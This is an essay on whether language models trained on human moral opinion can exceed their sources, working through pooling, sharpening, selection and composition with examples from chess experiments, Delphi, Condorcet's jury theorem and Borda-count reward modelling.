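# Whether learners can exceed their training data: average opinion, best opinion and reflective closure

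## The circularity objection and three meanings of "cannot exceed"

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from human writing and people's ratings of their answers. Philosophers and engineers have proposed using AI to help people reason better about right and wrong. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) calls such a system an artificial moral assistant and describes a range of designs. At one extreme, the system makes moral judgments in place of the user. In more modest designs, the user supplies the moral principles and takes an active part in the deliberation.

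Critics doubt that an assistant of this kind could teach people anything about morality. Their argument, the circularity objection, is that an AI trained on human moral opinion can only return that opinion, and so cannot improve it. An early statement is Responsible Intelligent Systems' blog post *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?* (2018), which responds to the suggestion that people could train an AI to tell good from evil and then "use it to teach us morality". The post argues that machine learning systems copy the biases of whoever supplies their training examples, and probably magnify them.

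The objection depends on the general claim that a learner cannot exceed what it learned from. This claim is ambiguous, because "what it learned from" could mean the average of the opinions in the training data, the best of those opinions, or everything that careful reflection on them could reach.

### The argument in five steps

Few of the critics set out their reasoning formally. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

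1. A language model takes its moral judgments from a body of human moral opinion: the text it imitates and the ratings people give its answers.
2. A learner cannot exceed what it learned from.
3. So the model's moral judgments are no better than the human moral opinion in its training data.
4. To improve human morality, a system must offer better moral judgments than people already have.
5. So a language model trained on human moral opinion cannot improve human morality.

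Premise 1 has plenty of support. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that what people now call AI ethics is an extension of the ethics of AI designers, and sometimes of users, because designers choose the values and the training methods. Lu adds that current language models do not reason morally, since they cannot work out for themselves which principles they should follow. This argument concerns whose ethics the machine has and leaves open how good its answers are. A student who took every principle from her teachers might still apply them better than they do.

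Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, defends something close to premise 2 in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). She compares the training algorithm to the surface of a mirror and the training data to the light that falls on it. Training makes the algorithm better at reproducing the data's patterns in new outputs. In an interview with New Humanist in autumn 2024, she said that an AI mirror can reflect only the past, because all its data come from the past, and that machines "won't do any better" than the people whose decisions they reflect. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's summary of the book also describes these mirrors as pointing backward.

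Part of Vallor's evidence is a puzzle that the models of that time got wrong. Researchers gave them an easy variant of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, in which only the goat had to cross. The models proposed several pointless trips, apparently because the wording resembled the harder puzzle. The error supports her claim that those models were matching familiar patterns. It only weakly supports a limit on every system that learns from human data, since a later model trained on the same kind of data could solve the puzzle.

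Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, reach a similar conclusion by considering consumer demand. People prefer machines whose moral judgments match their own, so companies will tend to build in the values their users already hold. Users then let the machines make decisions for them, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma. Kenward and Sinclair think moral progress comes from people who persuade a majority to adopt what began as a minority view, and these reformers have less chance of persuading anyone about decisions that machines make. Machines that reflect prevailing values would therefore "calcify" them. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to English employment law, which still carries rules written for masters and servants, partly because newer legal frameworks rely on older ones.

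This argument does not require premise 2. Kenward and Sinclair allow that engineers could program a machine with more progressive values than its users have. They object that engineers would lack the democratic legitimacy to choose those values, and that people would probably resent moral instruction from a machine. They extrapolate the prediction about resentment from studies of how people react to other people who seem morally superior; in 2021 they knew of no research that tested it directly on machines. Their paper is evidence about what companies are likely to build and how users might respond, but it leaves open how good a learner's moral judgments could become.

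Other authors also worry about stagnation, which they call "value lock-in". According to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a model trained on the language of one moment may entrench that moment's values while society moves on. *ProgressGym* (2024) identifies the same danger in human ratings, which carry their raters' moral blind spots. But it proposes more learning from people as the remedy, using data from different periods to learn how moral opinion changes so that the system can continue the process. Anyone who thinks this could work rejects premise 2, at least in its simplest form.

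### The reply that the objection proves too much

People also learn morality from people. A child gets her first moral opinions from parents, teachers, laws and books, and many of her later opinions build on these. If no learner could exceed what it learned from, no pupil could hold a better moral view than the people who taught her, and moral opinion could not improve from one generation to the next. Most people believe that it has improved, on slavery for instance. So premise 2, read as a claim about all learners, is false.

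Philosophers say that an argument "proves too much" when the same reasoning would also establish something its defenders reject. Vallor defends the argument but would clearly reject the wider conclusion, since she insists in the New Humanist interview that human beings do not "mindlessly regurgitate" their parents' ideas.

The reply shows that the objector must give up the general claim about learners, but it does not show that any machine has exceeded its data. The objector can still restrict premise 2 to machines and name something that people have and machines lack. Vallor does this in Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024). She says people can rearrange the patterns they have taken in, and do so when they assert new moral claims, whereas machines recirculate the same patterns "with slight statistical variations". She also reports that after her talks someone in the audience usually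 objects that human minds only match patterns too. The "proves too much" reply requires only that people get their moral education from one another and sometimes improve on it, so it does not depend on that view of the mind.

After Vallor's answer, the dispute is about whether a trained model can rearrange what it has learned in ways that matter. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, doubts that the contrast is so sharp. Vallor herself describes generative AI as producing novel outputs of the same general kind as its training data, and Hudson compares this to a person who learns colour words from a few examples and then applies them correctly to things she has never seen. The comparison shows that imitation can extend a practice to new cases, but this is a smaller achievement than correcting the practice.

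An objector can also keep premise 2 for both people and machines but set a higher limit, by counting everything that reflection on the material could bring out as part of "what it learned from". On this reading, a reformer who argued from her neighbours' own principles would not have exceeded what she learned from.

### How a language model learns from people

Which ceiling is plausible depends partly on how training works. A model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, at each point in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of helpful answers. Aeon's *Can philosophy help us get a grip on the consequences of AI?* explains that this moves the model from the most likely continuation towards the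 most helpful one. Next, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training steers the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, work out what pure imitation implies for moral questions. Their target is Delphi, a system that returned moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. Its training data consisted of pairs, each with a situation *s* and an annotator's judgment *j*, and a system of this kind typically learns by minimising the quantity

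−Σ log p(*j* | *s*),

where p(*j* | *s*) is the probability the model gives to that judgment in that situation. The sum gets smaller as the model puts more probability on what the annotators actually wrote. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators call an act wrong and 40 call it acceptable. The sum is then at its lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of exactly 60%. Talat and colleagues conclude that the best one could expect of such a model is roughly the result of polling the population that supplied the data, at the time it supplied them.

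The final step is sampling, in which the program draws an answer using the trained model's probabilities. The operator controls the draw by setting a number called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the model in the example answers "wrong" 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the figure rises to 69%, or 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%. Giving the most common answer more often than the sources gave it is called sharpening, so even a model that has learned the sources' proportions perfectly need not reproduce them in its answers.

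The ratings also make the learner less dependent on imitation, because raters may prefer an answer that none of them would have written. But raters cannot be relied on to mark down a mistake they all share, which is the blind spot *ProgressGym* refers to.

### Three ceilings

A source here is a person whose judgments or writing are in the training data. On the average version of premise 2, a learner cannot do better than the mean of its sources. Talat and colleagues come closest to it. They title one part of their critique "The Tyranny of the Mean" and argue that systems like Delphi treat the average view as the morally correct one.

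The best-opinion version sets the limit higher, at the best opinion in the data. "Best" can mean the one person who is right most often, or it can mean the best answer that any source gives to each question, which may come from a different person each time. Taking each answer from the source best placed to know it is called selection.

On the closure version, a learner cannot reach anything outside the reflective closure of its data. The reflective closure of a body of opinion is everything one could reach from it by reasoning, comparing cases and removing inconsistencies, without new experience. Vallor comes close to this version in a passage from her book, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, where she describes AI as holding people fascinated by "endless permutations of a reflected past". Her complaint is that these permutations, though they can be new, contain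 only old material.

A small example shows how the ceilings differ. Three sources, A, B and C, each answer eight yes/no moral questions. A tick marks a right answer.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 50% |
| Source B | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | | 37.5% |
| Source C | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 50% |
| Average of the sources | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 46% |
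| Majority answer | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 62.5% |
| Best answer to each question | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 75% |
| With composition | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 87.5% |

A learner that matched the poll, giving each answer as often as the sources do, would be right 46% of the time over many trials, which is the sources' average accuracy. One that always gave the majority answer would score 62.5%, better than even A or C, the best single sources, because the three people make their mistakes on different questions. On question 6 the majority is wrong and only C is right, so a learner needs selection to get it right, and some way to tell that C should be trusted there.

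All three sources get question 7 wrong, but the right answer follows from the right answers to 2 and 6. Suppose question 2 is whether it is wrong to hurt an animal for fun, question 6 is whether hooking a fish hurts it, and question 7 is whether fishing for fun is wrong, and that the right answer to each is yes. A and B accept that hurting an animal for fun is wrong but deny that the hook hurts the fish. C knows that the hook hurts but rejects the principle. No source accepts both premises, so none draws the conclusion. Composition is combining claims held by different sources into a conclusion none of them held, and here it brings the score to 87.5%. A learner won't necessarily take this step, because it could instead treat the unanimous "no" on question 7 as evidence that the "yes" on 2 or 6 is wrong.

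None of these methods can settle question 8, because nothing that any source believes bears on it. The answer might depend, for example, on how a practice feels to people no one has ever asked. A learner could guess correctly, but to do better than guess it would need new input, meaning evidence from outside the recorded opinions, such as experience, experiment or the reactions of those affected. The errors on questions 7 and 8 are both shared errors, meaning that most or all sources make them. Pooling the answers therefore removes neither, and in this example reasoning can correct only the error on question 7.

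The average version thus sets the lowest ceiling and is the strongest claim. A learner that scores 62.5% in a case like this one refutes it without refuting the closure version.

### Better by what standard

The right answers in the table are stipulated. Ethics has no agreed answer key, and Talat and colleagues think it a category error to look for one. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean guess fell very near the true weight. They point out that morality has nothing like the ox's weight, which anyone can check. Yet they also write that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even in parts of Europe where most people support it. That judgment appeals to a standard other than majority opinion, whether or not anyone can measure answers against it.

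People who raise the circularity objection need such a standard as much as their opponents do, because denying that AI can improve human morality assumes that the idea of improvement makes sense. Moral realists, who believe that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks, can say that a learner exceeds its sources when it gets more of those answers right. Anti-realists deny that there are such answers, but they can still rank judgments by consistency, freedom from factual error, or what people would accept after reflecting on their values. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective with fixed resources, and does not assume that everyone would converge on one correct morality. Under Kenward and Sinclair's Minimal Principle, values improve if they change behaviour in a way that makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering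 substantially less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They offer this as one sufficient sign of progress and allow that there are others.

The choice of standard matters most for the closure version. If "better" means "what the sources would accept on reflection, with no new experience", then nothing outside the reflective closure can count as better, and the closure version is true by definition. A realist can allow for a better answer to question 8, and so can an anti-realist who lets new experience count.

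The distinction also matters for experiments. *Position* (2026) observes that existing evaluations of moral competence mostly measure whether models reflect human moral priorities, and do not assess whether they can apply normative principles to particular cases. A test that scores a model by its agreement with the majority cannot give a higher score to an answer that is better than the majority's, so a ceiling on such a test may result from the scoring method rather than the model's ability.

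Better judgment is also different from better conduct. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) use an invented diner, Flora, to illustrate the ways a person might want to improve. Flora is unsure what to order. She might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian and order the roast beef anyway. She might act on her values but wrongly believe that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or her core values might be mistaken, if she gives animal welfare too little weight. An assistant with no better moral opinions than Flora's could remind her of her resolution before she orders, or correct her belief about the beef's carbon footprint. Premise 4, that a system can improve human morality only by offering better moral judgments, is therefore too strong. The objection is strongest against the hope that AI could correct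 core values, such as the weight Flora gives animal welfare.

Better judgment need not lead to better conduct either. Kenward and Sinclair point to evidence that people profess more progressive values than the ones that guide much of their behaviour. A machine could answer moral questions better than anyone in its training data without changing what its users do, such as whether they order beef.

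## Passing the average: how pooling many opinions removes errors

The average version, that a learner can do no better than the mean of its sources, is true of a learner that gives each answer exactly as often as its sources do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* and show that a small change in how the learner answers can be enough to exceed that mean.

### Why an exact imitator scores the average

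Suppose that *k* sources answer questions. Source *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability fᵢ(*y* | *x*), and for each question in the training data one source, picked at random, supplies the answer. The probability of finding answer *y* next to question *x* is then the average of the sources' probabilities:

f̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ fᵢ(*y* | *x*)

With unlimited data, and no restriction on what it can represent, a model trained to imitate these answers ends up with exactly f̄. Now give every answer a score, and let R(f) be the average score of anyone who answers with the probabilities f. A learner that follows f̄ in effect picks a source at random for each question and copies that source's answer, so its average score is the mean of theirs:

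R(f̄) = (1/*k*) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The mean of a set of numbers is never larger than the largest of them, so the imitator never beats its best source (Proposition 1). This is why the learner that matched the poll in the earlier example did worse than its two best sources. It could have equalled them only if all three sources were equally good.

The analysis already assumes unlimited data, so more training would not raise this limit. But the limit does depend on the assumption that every source is equally likely to answer every question. Real people write more about what they know, which gives a learner some chance of selecting the better-informed answer. Zhang and colleagues leave that case to later work.

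### What sharpening changes

Proposition 1 covers a model that answers at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the most common answer, so its answers are in effect the result of a vote among its sources. By Proposition 2, a learner beats its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the most common answers score better on average than the best source. (The proof uses a slightly different temperature formula from the one given earlier, but the result is the same as the temperature approaches zero.) In the example of A, B and C, the majority answers beat the best source, so a model would too at a low enough temperature.

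Proposition 3 shows that a learner can outperform its teacher even when it has only one. Suppose a teacher knows the answer to every yes/no question but is distracted 40% of the time and then answers at random. Half of her random answers are right by luck, so she is right 80% of the time, and so is an exact imitator. But the right answer is still her more common one on every question, so a learner at a temperature near zero makes no mistakes.

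In Proposition 4 the sources know different things. Suppose ten people each know a different tenth of a subject and guess at the rest. On yes/no questions, each of them scores 55%. On any given question, one person knows the answer and the guesses of the other nine split evenly, so the right answer makes up 55% of the data. It is the most common answer to every question, so the sharpened learner scores 100%.

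This depends on the nine guessing at random. If they share a misconception and choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer makes up only 46% of the data. The sharpened learner then gets that question wrong every time, while an exact imitator would get it right 46% of the time.

### Condorcet's arithmetic

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the underlying principle for juries in 1785. Suppose three voters face a yes/no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With more voters, this figure climbs towards 100%, or falls towards zero if each voter is wrong more often than right.

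| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with a shared error on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 70% |

In the last column, everyone gives the same wrong answer to 30% of the questions. On the other 70%, the voters err independently and each is right about 86% of the time, which keeps individual accuracy at 60% overall. Three such voters do slightly better than three fully independent ones. But a crowd's accuracy can't exceed 70%, however many voters it has, because everyone gets the other 30% wrong.

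Voters can also depend on one another without all making the same mistake. Suppose 99 people split into three equal groups, and each group copies its own teacher's opinions. If each teacher is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of the 99 is right about 65% of the time, the same as if only the three teachers had voted. Since people get much of their morality from parents, teachers and books, a million moral opinions may amount to far fewer than a million independent votes.

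When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the vote. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated up to 100 sources, each of which knew only a fraction of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs generated from these sources' beliefs. With 100 sources who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero, because about 20 sources agreed on the truth about each fact while the other 80 were split among many falsehoods. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources, as Proposition 1 predicts.

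A yes/no moral question has only one wrong answer, so the people who get it wrong all give the same answer. The right answer therefore needs more than half the vote to win. This makes pooling harder than it was for Abreu and colleagues' invented facts, where a fifth of the vote was enough.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their account by training models to play chess. They made several training sets from human games on Lichess, a free chess website, each containing only games by players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record. They received no board, rules or player ratings, and they lost a game if they failed to make a legal move in five attempts. To rate the models, the researchers had them play 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

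At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 (one passage of the paper puts the first nearer 1450). They passed the best players in their data only at low temperatures. This result is stronger than needed to refute the claim that a learner can't exceed the average of its data, because a model that beats its best source also beats the mean.

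Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish's estimates to compare the moves one model made at temperature 0.001 with those it would have made at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by over five in some positions. Their explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and different players blunder in different ways. The sound move is therefore more common than any particular blunder.

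The proofs assume that every source answers every question, which isn't true in this experiment. After about 15 moves, most chess positions are unique, so there is no set of players' moves to pool. The model has to estimate what players would do from what they did in similar positions. Its success suggests that a learner can pool opinions even on cases that no source has considered, as long as they resemble cases that sources have. An assistant that answers moral questions would need to do this all the time.

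The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not pass them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its training data contained too little disagreement, so they measured disagreement in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. For each position they computed the entropy of the players' moves, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of players who made each move, and divided it by log₂ of the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players choose every legal move equally often. The average was highest in the data from players rated up to 1000, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500. The researchers suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

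The measurements fit this explanation but do not establish it. They cover only three training sets and mostly leave out the middle of the game, where few positions recur. Better players may also agree because more of them find the best move, rather than because they share the same misunderstandings. Only the second would be shared error, and entropy does not distinguish between them. Even if this explanation is wrong, the third model's failure does not support the average version. The model did not pass the best players in its data, but that does not show that it failed to pass the average player, who was weaker.

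Zhang and colleagues also warn that the two successes came from removing errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. A player rated 1000 could have made any one of the good moves, but the model made them more reliably.

### Children who speak better than their parents

Children can also use a language more accurately than the people they learn it from. Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, describes a deaf child, Simon, who learned American Sign Language only from his parents, both of whom had not learned it until their late teens. When his parents signed verbs of motion, they produced the required elements correctly 70 to 75% of the time and otherwise made inconsistent errors. Simon produced the same elements correctly almost 90% of the time.

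Simon's parents resemble the distracted teacher of Proposition 3, because their most frequent form was usually the right one and their mistakes varied. *When Learners Surpass Their Models* (2014) reproduces his results with a "frequency boosting" learning algorithm, which uses the source's most common form more often than the source did. But Simon did not fully master one part of the language, the classifiers, a complicated set of signs that even children of native signers learn late, although he used them more consistently than his parents did.

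One child is weak evidence, but researchers have since found the same tendency in the laboratory. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught adults and children aged five to seven an artificial language in which one element appeared unpredictably. The adults reproduced the inconsistency, while many of the children made the language more regular. In a related experiment that Newport reports, nouns were followed unpredictably by *ka* 67% of the time and by *po* 33% of the time. Adults copied this split almost exactly, but children used *ka* about 90% of the time. A model that had learned the 67/33 split would also produce *ka* about 90% of the time if sampled at a temperature of about 0.32.

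Copying proportions can make adults less accurate. Hudson Kam and Newport describe older experiments in which people predicted which of two lights would flash next. If light A flashed at random 70% of the time, adults soon predicted A about 70% of the time. Someone who does this is right on 0.7² + 0.3² of the trials, or 58%, while someone who always predicts A is right on 70%. But adults do not always match proportions. With three lights, they chose the most frequent one more often than it flashed, and in one such experiment half the adults chose it at least 90% of the time.

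Sharpening improved Simon's signing because his parents were usually right. Children in the *ka* and *po* experiment also sharpened, even though there was no right answer. If Simon's parents had made one particular mistake 70% of the time, sharpening would presumably have made that mistake more regular. But children don't always adopt the most common form. They learn a rare form well if it appears in a predictable context, and they sometimes make up their own rules.

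### Delphi and the moral opinions of a crowd

Delphi, the system that Talat and colleagues criticised, is the most direct attempt to train a model on a crowd's moral opinions. It was trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). It learned more than a list of verdicts, and its judgment of an act could change with the reason for it. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

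Delphi agreed with the crowd on 92.8% of situations it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model that was not trained on the collection. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' first paper on the system, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), said that Delphi predicted "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. The 2025 wording is more accurate, because the test measures only agreement with the crowd.

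Other tests of the system also used voting. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the developers asked three crowdworkers whether a moral judgment from the model was plausible and took the majority view as the right answer. If each worker is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Voting does not correct for opinions the workers share. *A Word on Machine Ethics* also complained that the developers had given no information about who the workers were. The 2025 paper reports that they were mostly educated white people in the United States and acknowledges that a system built this way is susceptible to their "shared prejudices".

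After Delphi's release, the public quickly found answers that few people would defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion, and that visitors could prompt it into racist and sexist verdicts. Some of these answers may reflect the crowd's prejudices. The $15 million answer looks more like a failure to handle large numbers, since it is hard to believe that most of the workers would have agreed with it. Delphi's failures alone therefore do not show how much error its sources shared.

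### Language models against individual annotators

To test whether a model can outperform the average person on a moral task, researchers have to score the model and individual people in the same way. Skorski and Landowska (2025) did this in *Beyond Human Judgment*, using more than 250,000 annotations that nearly 700 people had made on tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles. The annotators marked whether each text expressed any of five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, did the same task.

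The annotators often disagreed, so Skorski and Landowska had no ready-made answer key. They used a statistical method that jointly estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each theme is to be present in each text, giving more weight to reliable annotators. They then treated each language model as one more annotator and ranked it among the humans, where the models typically came in the top quarter. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the themes that were present, compared with 52.7% for the humans, but they wrongly reported a theme 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the humans.

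The models had therefore done better than the average annotator, at least on this scoring. But the task was to notice, for example, that a text appeals to fairness, not to judge whether the appeal is sound, so a person with terrible moral opinions could be very good at it. The annotators were also not strictly the models' sources, since the models had learned from far more text than these people wrote.

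To estimate whether a theme is present, the scoring method also multiplies the probabilities of the individual annotators' answers. This is valid only if the annotators make their mistakes independently, which is the point in question here. If every annotator missed a theme, the method would most likely mark it absent, and a model's detection of it would count as a false positive. Skorski and Landowska looked at a selection of texts in which a model had found much more moral content than the humans had. An independent expert agreed with the model in most of these cases, including some in which no human had marked anything. This suggests that the annotators shared some errors and that the models did not share all of them, though the evidence comes from one expert and a selected set of texts.

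The way researchers build the answer key can reverse the conclusion. A month earlier, in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), the same two researchers had reported that language models miss too much moral content, especially loyalty and sanctity, and do worse than smaller models trained specifically for the task. They counted a theme as present if at least one annotator had marked it. This rule adds many more themes to the key, so the same answers appear to miss a larger share of them.

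### What training on ratings does with disagreement

Chatbots learn from people's ratings as well as from their writing, so Proposition 1 does not describe them fully. The second model, which learns to predict the ratings, usually works from comparisons between two answers. It assumes that raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

e^u(*a*) / (e^u(*a*) + e^u(*b*)),

where u is the score. The formula has no place for who the rater is, so the second model has to fit one set of scores to people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, given enough comparisons, it ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. Since the chatbot learns to favour the highest-scoring answer, the outcome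 resembles an election more than a poll.

The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are two possible answers, but it may not be when there are three. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its Borda count is 60%. B gets only 40% of the votes against A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its count is (40% + 100%) / 2, or 70%. The chatbot learns to give B, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that training on ratings inherits from Borda's rule. It could also be an advantage in a moral dispute, since the rule favours an answer that nobody ranks last.

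Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that this voting works well if raters differ only by random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The result then matches a ranking by average benefit to raters. This noise is the equivalent of Condorcet's independent errors. It cancels out, so the chatbot can learn a better ranking than a typical rater would usually produce.

When the disagreement has a cause, the result can be quite different. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students, so training on their ratings makes it mention the grant less. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains ten. Mentioning it would benefit users by 1.2 units on average,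 but 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out. Collecting more ratings would not change this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

### When moral errors are shared

Whether pooling improves moral opinion therefore depends on whether people's moral errors cancel out. Some errors do, such as when a rater reads a description too quickly or judges a stranger harshly because she slept badly. Biases can cancel out too. If everyone in a town sides with their own friends in a quarrel between neighbours, the biases favour different people, and the town's collective verdict may be fairer than almost anyone's own. On questions like these, a model that learns from many people and sharpens what it has learned could give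 better moral judgments than the average person, and perhaps better than any of the people it learned from.

Support for slavery was a different kind of error, similar to the Pell Grant problem but on a much larger scale. In a society that depends on slave labour, many free people profit from it, and the rest grew up with the same laws, sermons and schoolbooks, so their biases all favour the same answer. Enslaved people have the strongest reason to object but the least opportunity to write anything down, so they barely appear among the sources.

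Suppose that 10% of the writing in such a society condemns slavery. An exact imitator trained on it would condemn slavery 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure falls to about 1%, and near zero the model almost never condemns it. Sharpening removes the right answer as if it were noise, which makes the learner worse than the average of its sources. A learner could do better only if it had a reason to trust the minority, as selection requires.

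A model trained on today's writing would condemn slavery because most writers now do. People changed their minds about slavery before the model was trained, and pooling their opinions only reproduces that change. If most people today share some other moral error, a model that pools their opinions will repeat it, probably more consistently than they do.

This limits how far anyone can use Condorcet's theorem against the circularity objection. The theorem requires that people be right more often than wrong about the question. Someone can check this for chess or the weight of an ox, but on a contested moral question, the parties dispute whether most people are right. The theorem can support confidence in the majority's view of everyday promises and insults, where there is little reason to suspect a common bias, but not in its view of the questions that moral reformers raise.

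Someone who rejects right answers in ethics, and measures improvement by consistency instead, has another reason to be cautious about pooling. In a changed version of the earlier fishing example, one of the three people accepts both premises and concludes that fishing for fun is wrong. The second still accepts only the principle about hurting animals, the third accepts only that the hook hurts, and neither objects to fishing. Each person is consistent, but two of them accept the principle, two agree that the hook hurts, and two deny that fishing is wrong. A learner that took the majority answer to each question would therefore hold less coherent opinions than any of its sources.

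A learner would benefit from being able to tell when its sources' errors are not independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They applied it to ratings from people who had received different instructions, some to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones. A statistic that measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves was 0.89 for the first set of ratings and 0.77 for the second. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets, a sign that the raters were applying different standards. The same method could in principle reveal that a minority of students feels very differently about the Pell Grant. But it works by detecting disagreement, so it can't detect a moral mistake that every rater makes.

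## Passing the best source: selecting and combining what different people know

Pooling gives every opinion the same weight, so it fails wherever most people share a mistake. A learner could avoid some of those mistakes by trusting doctors about medicine and lawyers about law. It could also combine what a doctor and a lawyer know to answer a question that neither could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues call the first skill selection and the second skill generalization. They distinguish both from skill denoising, which removes independent errors by sharpening. Selection can make a learner better than its best source, but only generalization, which includes composition, can produce an answer better than the best one in its data.

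### What selection requires

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer answer a large set of yes/no questions, half of them medical and half legal. The doctor is right on 90% of the medical questions and 50% of the legal ones, and the lawyer's scores are reversed. Both score 70% overall. If they write equally often about every question, a learner that exactly imitates their writing also scores 70%.

Now suppose each of them writes 80% of the text about their own subject. On a medical question, the imitator gives the doctor's answer 80% of the time and the lawyer's 20% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. The same goes for law. The imitator now beats both of its sources without any sharpening and without being told which of them is the doctor.

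| | Medicine | Law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Lawyer | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Exact imitator, both write equally about everything | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Exact imitator, each writes 80% of the text on their own subject | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Exact imitator, each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Learner at a temperature near zero, each writes 80% of the text on their own subject | 90% | 90% | 90% |
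| Best answer that either of them gives to each question | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last row assumes that the doctor and the lawyer make their mistakes independently, so the lawyer is right on half of the medical questions the doctor gets wrong.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two sources, *a* and *b*, as Theorem 2.1. Let r(*a*, *x*) be the score that source *a* can expect on question *x*, and let g(*a* | *x*) be the probability that an answer to *x* in the training data comes from *a*. An exact imitator can beat both sources only if

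average over *x* of [r(*a*, *x*) − r(*b*, *x*)] × [g(*a* | *x*) − g(*b* | *x*)] > 0

The product is positive on questions where the better source writes more, and negative where the worse source writes more. So the theorem requires that, on balance, each source writes more than the other on the questions where it is better.

The condition follows from the imitator's expected score on question *x*, which is g(*a* | *x*) r(*a*, *x*) + g(*b* | *x*) r(*b*, *x*). Since the two probabilities add up to one, the imitator's lead over *a* is g(*b* | *x*) [r(*b*, *x*) − r(*a*, *x*)], and its lead over *b* is g(*a* | *x*) [r(*a*, *x*) − r(*b*, *x*)]. It beats both sources only if both leads are positive on average. Their sum must then be positive on average too, which is the condition.

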